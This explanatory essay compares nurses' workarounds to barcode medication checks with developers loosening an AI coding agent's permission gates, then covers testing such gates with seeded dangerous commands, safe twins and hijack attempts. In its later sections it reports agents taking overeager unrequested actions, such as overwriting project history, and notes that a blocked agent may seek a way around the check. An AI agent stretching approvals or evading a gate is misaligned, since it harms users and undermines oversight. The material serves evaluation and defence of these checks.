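They also listed 31 probable causes. Twelve concerned how the hospital organized its work, 11 concerned the technology, and the rest concerned the task, the patient or the building. Many were mundane, like smudged barcodes and weak wireless signals. Some came from attempts to solve an earlier problem. After batteries died, staff kept their machines charging all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some drug barcodes and made them unreadable.

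Nurses copied patients' wristbands to save time and effort. The software required them to scan a wristband, and they could scan a copy without going to the bedside. Koppel and colleagues found copies on carts, doorjambs and clipboards, and some nurses wore several on their sleeves. A nurse who scans the wrong copy can give one patient's drugs to another while the software shows a match.

Carts that had to stay outside patients' rooms caused a different workaround. Some were too large to fit through, and others had to stay plugged in. Nurses scanned the drugs in the hallway, then took the scanner into the room and scanned the patient. If the drugs were meant for someone else, the warning appeared on the cart's screen, where they couldn't see it.

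Unreadable barcodes could lead nurses to scan one packet several times. Suppose a nurse has four packets that she believes each hold a 50 mg tablet, and she scans one of them four times. If another packet holds a different strength or a similar-looking drug, the software cannot detect it.

The override logs gave only a rough idea of what was wrong. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drug doses and 4.2% of patient identifications. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, the stated reason was only that the barcode wouldn't scan, which could mean a bad barcode, a broken scanner or something else. The reasons for patient overrides were more useful because 3,631 of the 6,035 involved a missing or unreadable wristband, which a hospital can replace.

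Patients lost real protection when staff went around the scanner. Over one year, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 warnings of a wrong drug or patient that apparently led staff to change what they were doing, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

### Workarounds in four Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how often nurses used workarounds or whether more errors occurred when they did. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) examined both questions by having observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what the observers were recording.

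Nurses used at least one workaround for 3,633 of 5,793 doses, or 62.7%. The conclusion of the 2018 paper's abstract gives 66%, but this appears to be a mistake. The same abstract reports that 36% of workarounds were procedural, such as not scanning at all, and a later paper gives the number of these as 1,307. That is 36% of 3,633, but only 34% of the about 3,823 doses that a 66% rate would mean.

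A further 28% of workarounds involved scanning the patient, often because the patient wasn't wearing a wristband. Another 11% involved scanning the drug, and these included scanning for several patients at once and ignoring alerts.

In that later paper, from 2020, van der Veen and colleagues looked for conditions that made workarounds more likely. The strongest predictor was having six or more patients per nurse, compared with five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61, 95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). Before adjustment, nurses used workarounds for 85% of doses at the higher ratio and 45% at the lower one. Workarounds were also more common in the evening round than in the morning round (odds ratio 3.60).

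Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer ones, so training aimed only at beginners would probably miss most of the problem. Workload is a more plausible explanation, but some of its apparent effect could come from other differences between the four hospitals. They averaged 4, 5, 6 and 7 patients per nurse, and each used different barcode software.

### Whether workarounds cause errors

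In the 2018 paper, doses with a workaround had about three times the odds of an administration error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This doesn't prove the workarounds caused the errors. A nurse with seven patients may skip a scan because she is rushed and make a mistake for the same reason. Making her scan every dose could then leave her even less time for the next patient.

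The types of error also make it doubtful that workarounds simply caused the errors. Omissions, in which the patient didn't get an ordered dose, made up 78% of the errors. Drugs that nobody had ordered accounted for 8% and wrong doses for 6%. A scan can catch many wrong drugs and some wrong doses, but when a nurse forgets a drug, there is nothing to scan. If the observers counted the missing scan as a workaround, the omission would have caused the workaround.

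Some workarounds could still cause omissions. If a nurse records a tablet as given and leaves before the patient swallows it, her colleagues won't know that the patient still needs it. A nurse who doesn't open the electronic record at the bedside may also overlook a drug that is due.

An odds ratio for wrong drugs and wrong doses alone would be better evidence of the effect of skipping a scan, and a randomized trial would be better still. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest testing whether pharmacy technicians could take over the drug round, but this would change the workload as well as the scanning. A trial could instead ensure that every patient on some randomly chosen wards has a readable wristband. If errors fell on those wards while staffing stayed the same, the workarounds had probably been causing some of the errors.

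### When a workaround serves the patient

Some workarounds are attempts to look after a patient. A nurse may skip scanning a wristband because the patient is asleep, or give an urgent drug before the order has reached the system. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds and thought some could benefit patients.

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied how nurses feel about going around the check. They mapped the official procedure for giving drugs at each of two Australian hospitals, then watched where nurses departed from it. They observed 91 full or partial shifts and interviewed nurses and the staff who ran the electronic medication systems. The study had 113 participants in total.

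Most nurses in Debono and colleagues' study felt torn between following policy and being a good nurse. They saw workarounds as a sign of expertise, but also as unsafe for patients and themselves. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds, even though the researchers routinely saw them on the wards. A hospital that relies on asking its staff will therefore miss some workarounds, and will likely miss more if nurses expect to be punished for admitting to them. The researchers want hospitals to discuss workarounds openly.

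The study was about nurses' experiences, so it can't show which workarounds helped patients. A nurse may believe she is saving a patient trouble while removing the only check that would have caught her mistake.

In *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, Lichtner and Dowding point out that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes the checks before giving the drug, and does so for one patient at a time. This gives a practical way to judge workarounds. Leaving the cart in the hallway does little harm if the nurse goes back to read the screen before giving the dose. Scanning everything after the patient has taken the drug can't prevent an error, even though it produces a complete record.

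### Substitute barcodes

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices currently advises hospitals to take steps against scanning "proxy" barcodes, which stand in for the code on the actual patient or product. ECRI's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* covers 93 respondents, nearly all in the United States. In 2026, only 53% said they had fully adopted this advice, and 42% said they had partly adopted it. One obstacle was that hospitals could not prevent the practice, since nurses could even find barcode images online.

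Hospitals can remove some substitutes by changing the packaging. A premixed drug may carry both the manufacturer's barcode and another on the pharmacy's label. If the pharmacy leaves its barcode off, the nurse has to scan the product itself. In the survey, 58% of respondents had fully adopted this measure.

Telling nurses to scan the real barcode won't help if that barcode doesn't work. The guidance also calls for a procedure for nurses to follow when a barcode won't scan, and 74% of respondents had fully adopted one. But some respondents said nurses often choose the first reason on the override list, such as a broken scanner, so nobody finds out that the barcode was at fault.

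Hospitals can also accidentally encourage nurses to scan substitute barcodes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 qualitative studies from six countries. It lists comparing and reporting the scanning performance of units and nurses among the barriers to proper use. Scanning a copy counts as a scan, so nurses under pressure to raise their scanning rates have a reason to keep copies within reach.

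### How developers loosen an agent's permissions

Users of AI agents also avoid checks. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were turned off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had either turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

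These choices aren't always workarounds. Claude Code offers them as settings, so a developer working alone breaks no rules by using them. A setting that lets one project's tests run without a prompt can be sensible, and a developer may turn off all checks on a spare machine that holds nothing of value. Either setting would be a workaround at a company that requires engineers to approve each command.

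Many of the rules were much broader than permission to run a test. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are of all users, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one.

A rule that allows all Python scripts has much the same flaw as a wristband barcode on a cart. The gate matches any command that starts with "python", regardless of what the script will do.

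Anthropic's figures come from an article explaining why it made auto mode the default, and they don't show why users loosened their permissions. Habit and irritation are likely reasons, given how many routine prompts users approve. Gusto, a technology company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning off checks entirely. This is a sensible response to fatigue because it removes most of the prompts while keeping a check.

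Anthropic adds that the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which it considers evidence that the check is useful. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured earlier, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would include a refusal even if the agent never did anything wrong. Gusto would have to examine the refused actions to find out whether the check was useful.

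The broad rules that auto mode suspends take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to run one blocked command may therefore bring back a rule they wrote months ago and have forgotten. Claude Code could show the user these rules at that moment and offer to delete them.

When a check blocks an agent, the agent may also look for a way around it, so a developer investigating workarounds should examine the agent's behaviour as well as the user's.

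### Matching the repair to the cause

A health system described in Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* found the cause of some of its workarounds by looking at where scanning events occurred. The patient rooms with more events had little or no internet connection, which more training would not have fixed.

The same health system found that some wrong-patient scans occurred when several patients needed the same drug, such as acetaminophen, and nurses scanned the drug before the patient. Nursing directors put a STOP sign on the mobile computers to remind nurses to scan the patient first, and retrained staff on the policy. Wrong-patient scan errors fell, but we can't tell how much the sign contributed.

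Kuitunen and colleagues found workarounds in eight of their 11 studies, always in response to some barrier. They draw on a safety approach called Just Culture, which treats a risky shortcut differently from an honest mistake or reckless behaviour. Under this approach, managers should respond to shortcuts by removing whatever makes the safe choice difficult and any reward for the risky one. They should also coach people about the danger, but coaching alone would not replace a torn wristband or reduce the number of patients a nurse has.

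Several causes of workarounds on a ward have likely counterparts among people who use agents.

| Cause | On a ward | With an agent | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check fails on correct actions | The right drug has an unreadable barcode | The gate keeps stopping a harmless command | Test barcodes before drugs reach the ward; correct the rule that causes the false alarm |
| The check is hard to reach | The cart doesn't fit into the room | A prompt appears after the user has left for the day | Use a smaller device; let the agent do other work while it waits |
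| The check doesn't allow for normal variation | The order is for 4 mg, but the syringe holds 10 mg | A small change to an approved command triggers a new prompt | Stock the usual dose; offer a narrow rule that covers the variation |
| There are too many checks for the time available | A nurse has six or more patients | A user gets hundreds of prompts a day | Add staff; send routine actions to a model |
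| People trust the check too much | A nurse doesn't read the label because she expects an alarm | A user grants broad access because a classifier is running | Explain which errors the check can't catch |

The ward examples come from observation, but the agent examples are partly guesswork. Anthropic's data record which settings people changed, not what they were trying to do. A developer could find out by recording which prompt was on the screen when a user clicked "don't ask again" or turned off the checks. If most users did this after the tenth request to run the same tests, a narrow rule allowing those tests would probably be enough. If they did it after the gate wrongly blocked an urgent repair, users may need a quicker override.

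The developer should also watch some people at work, with their consent. A log can show that a user turned off the checks at 4:50 p.m., but not that they were about to leave and wanted the agent to finish overnight. Adding narrow rules wouldn't solve this, because the user can't predict every command the agent will need. They need a gate that handles routine actions without them and saves the remaining questions for the morning.

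Repairs can also introduce new problems, as the label that covered the barcode did. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but they expect new ones whenever the technology or the work changes. A developer who narrows a rule should check a few weeks later whether users have replaced it with a broader one.

Koppel and colleagues write that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". This is a useful standard for the "don't ask again" button. If a user has just approved a test command, the easiest choice should be to allow that command in that project. Allowing every Python script should take more effort, and the user should see an example of what else the rule would permit.

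## Testing whether the check still works

A developer who narrows users' broadest rules will send more commands through the approval check, but won't be able to tell from the log whether the check catches the wrong ones. Nurses in the Sydney study double-checked over 90% of the doses that required it, with no clear reduction in errors. An agent's approval log likewise records only that a check happened, because a click looks the same whether or not the user read the prompt.

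Counting reported mistakes isn't much better. The number of reports is

errors × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

so a low number can mean few errors or little detection.

### Errors that nobody reported

In 2002, Flynn and colleagues compared three ways of finding administration errors in 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. They applied all three to the same 2,556 doses, among which a pharmacist confirmed 457 errors.

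| Method | Errors found | Share of the 457 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% |
| Chart review | 17 | 4% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% |

Chart review did badly partly because a nurse who gives the wrong dose without noticing will record the right one. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covers 28 comparisons, also found that observation detects the most problems and incident reports the fewest.

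Serious errors go unreported too. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues matched incident reports with errors found at two Australian children's hospitals between 2016 and 2020. Observers saw 2,883 administration errors, 144 of which harmed a patient, and none had an incident report.

*What are incident reports telling us?*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, compares the prescribing errors found by an audit at two Sydney teaching hospitals with those that staff detected and reported. Of 2,224 potentially serious errors, staff detected 580 and reported 25. If they had detected twice as many and reported the same share of those, the hospitals would have received about 50 reports from the same number of errors. More reports can therefore be a sign that staff are detecting more errors, rather than making more. The hospital with more incident reports also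 had fewer errors at audit.

Users' complaints about an agent are equivalent to incident reports. The record of tool calls is better than a patient's chart because software logs the exact command, even if the agent's own account of it is wrong. A reviewer can approximate direct observation by randomly sampling actions that the gate allowed and comparing each one with the user's request and the action's result.

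The developer should still collect complaints, because different methods find different problems. A 1998 study by Jha and colleagues covered 617 injuries caused by drugs. Chart review found 65% of them and automated surveillance found 45%, but only 12% were found by both methods.

Random samples are good for finding unexpected errors but poor for measuring rare ones. In the earlier example, about 1 in 9,000 of the actions that passed the model check was wrong. A reviewer who read 300 of them would have only a 3% chance of seeing an error.

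### Choosing errors to plant

Seeded errors solve this problem. The developer plants known mistakes and counts how many the gate catches, so every test case shows whether the gate missed a mistake.

Real near misses are a good place to start. Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Like incident reports, though, these cases include only actions that somebody noticed. If an agent relied on an old approval that didn't cover its new action, and neither the agent nor the employee noticed, the set doesn't include that case.

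A developer can fill such gaps by writing seeded errors for each kind of mistake the gate should catch, such as a wrong target, too wide a scope or a borrowed password. Stretched approvals, where an agent treats a request as permitting more than it does, deserve the most cases because they account for most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined. One case might pair the request "Clean up the PR" with a command that overwrites the project's history.

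Each dangerous action in the test also needs a harmless counterpart, or a gate that blocks everything will get a perfect score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 such pairs in *Shall We Approve?*. In the dangerous version, an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. The "safe twin" has the same request and command, but the tool is harmless.

Their example is `make clean && make`, which programmers use to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A gate that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

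Wu and colleagues tested six existing approval systems, which allowed harm in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, has a model review the changes, and undoes the command if the model rejects them. It allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one of their 102 safe counterparts. They designed both the test and the system, and the test targets the specific weakness the system addresses, so its advantage may be smaller on other errors.

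The people who tune the gate shouldn't see all the seeded errors. Apollo Research retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A test that repeated only the earlier failures would have shown the improvement but not the new misses.

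### Planting them safely

A model can judge a planted command in a copy of a recorded session, so nothing has to run. To test a person, the developer can change only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. If the test must also show what the agent does after a refusal, it should run in a disposable environment with fake passwords and no network connection. Testing is harder in hospitals because a planted drug could reach a patient, so simulations are usually safer.

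The developer should run the whole set whenever the gate's model, its instructions or the agent changes. The set is also worth running on a schedule, in case something changes without anyone noticing. At one cent per check, as in the earlier example, 300 seeded errors cost $3. Testing people has more drawbacks, because each planted prompt takes up their time and may lead them to treat real dangers as drills.

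### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Software adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed four years of this testing at one European airport. The software planted threat images in 2.9% of bags. The data covered 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners.

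A screener's score depends partly on luck, since some images are harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

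Anthropic planted only one command per tester, so its experiment couldn't identify the careful reviewers. If a company planted errors in 2.9% of prompts, a reviewer who answers 100 prompts a day would take about seven working weeks to see 100 planted errors. The airport's figure may not apply to prompts, but a handful of tests is unlikely to rank reviewers well.

The airport's test also became less informative over time. As screeners' average scores rose, their scores varied less, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Screeners may have become more skilled or begun to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images as the average catch rate approaches 90%.

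The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners caught 79%, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners who did well on planted images also tended to do well in the covert tests. Planted images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or spotting a decline, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

Covert tests can also reveal failures elsewhere at the checkpoint, such as a poor manual search. An agent's developer likewise has to run some seeded errors through the whole system, with the same settings that users have. If the developer gives a seeded command directly to the agent's classifier, the test can't show that a user's permission rule would have let the command skip the classifier.

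Planting errors to measure how people work can also change how they work. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so planted images may keep screeners alert. But a catch rate measured when one bag in 34 contains a threat may not hold when real bombs almost never appear. Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no planted image.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,482 screeners who judged 642,035 planted threat images. They caught fewer as a session went on, especially when they were busy, but these effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. The decline among Anthropic's testers was much steeper. Screeners work at the X-ray machine for only about 20 minutes at a time and learn whether they caught each planted threat. It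 would be worth testing whether short sessions and feedback also help people who approve an agent's actions.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Claude Code's classifier has a 17% miss rate, but this was measured on only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30% (95% confidence interval). If a new version caught three more of the 52 and missed none that the old version caught, chance could still explain the improvement.

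A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a check misses 1% of errors, the chance that it catches all of 300 seeded errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 seeded errors with no misses, a developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. For n seeded errors with no misses, the upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 seeded errors without a miss.

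These limits apply only to errors like the ones planted, and only if the tests are independent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent, but about 4% if repeats of a scenario were bound to end the same way, because then there were only 72 independent tests.

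That evaluation is also a weak test of the gate, because testing a gate requires actions that would go through without it. With permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing for the gate to stop.

Detecting a decline also takes more tests than one might expect. Suppose a gate normally misses 10% of seeded errors, and the developer wants to notice if the miss rate doubles to 20%.

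| Seeded errors per test | Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alert at 10% | Chance of noticing a rise to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

So a small weekly test usually won't detect even a doubling of the miss rate in a single week, but the developer can add up the results over several weeks.

### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

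Seeded errors measure how well a gate detects mistakes, but developers also want to know whether it reduces harm in real use. Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from comparing flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the gap held at every severity level tested.

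The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic didn't publish how often its safety system flagged each kind of session. An invented example shows why the flagging rate matters.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

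Here, auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This happens whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The system could flag auto mode sessions more often simply because the agent works for longer and takes more actions in them. If it flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would have had 24 harmful sessions and manual approval would have had 63. Neither group includes harm in sessions that the system didn't flag.

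The grading model could also have made mistakes. If it wrongly reported harm equally often in both groups, those mistakes wouldn't create a gap by themselves. A bigger concern is that it might share the classifier's main weakness, misjudging consent. If both models take "Clean up the PR" to permit more than the user meant, the grading model will record the action as requested, and the 2.4% will leave out one of auto mode's failures. People could check for this by regrading a sample without knowing which mode the user had chosen.

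Users' choice of mode could also explain part of the gap. An engineer might use auto mode for ordinary programming but approve each action by hand when working on a live database, as the engineer at Gusto does. Manual sessions would then offer more opportunities for serious harm, so they could have a higher rate of it even if manual approval worked better. If people instead chose auto mode for long, ambitious jobs, the comparison could be biased in favor of manual approval. The 6.3% and 2.4% are therefore weak evidence about which mode is safer for the same work.

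### A fairer comparison

A randomized trial would keep users' choice of mode from biasing the comparison. Anthropic could recruit users who are willing to work in either mode and randomly assign half of them to each. It should analyze users in their original group even if they switch, because people who get frustrated with one mode may differ from those who stay.

The researchers would also need to look beyond flagged sessions. A model could screen every session, and people who don't know which mode was used could grade all the sessions it flags plus a random sample of the rest. The researchers should count harm per completed task as well as per session, since one auto mode session may contain much more work. They should also record delays and abandoned tasks, because a gate can reduce harm by preventing useful work.

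Such a trial would have to be large. If serious harm occurred in 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and auto mode halved that rate, the researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if a few heavy users contributed many of the sessions. The trial should exclude work where a mistake could be catastrophic, so it wouldn't show which mode is better for that work.

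An easier option is to run the classifier silently during manual sessions and record what it would have blocked. Reviewers could then compare the person's and the classifier's decisions on the same action, so differences in the work wouldn't affect the result. This wouldn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, but it could show whether people catch the consent mistakes that the classifier misses.

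### What to measure

The table lists suggested measures for an agent's gate. The thresholds are starting points, and a developer should adjust them for the potential harm and the gate's normal performance.

| Measure | What it shows | What should prompt a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors missed | How many known dangerous actions get through | 16 or more misses in 100 if 10 is normal, or any miss of an action that should meet a hard stop |
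| Safe twins blocked | Whether the gate can distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones that look similar | The gate blocks twins nearly as often as dangerous actions |
| Errors in a random sample of allowed actions | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant | One serious error, which should also join the seeded set |
| Planted prompts that people refuse | Whether people read what they approve | A catch rate too low to justify the time that approval takes |
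| Checks turned off and broad rules added | Whether users are going around the gate | A rise after a new rule or update |
| Reported incidents | Harm that somebody noticed | One serious incident (a fall in reports is no reason to relax the gate) |
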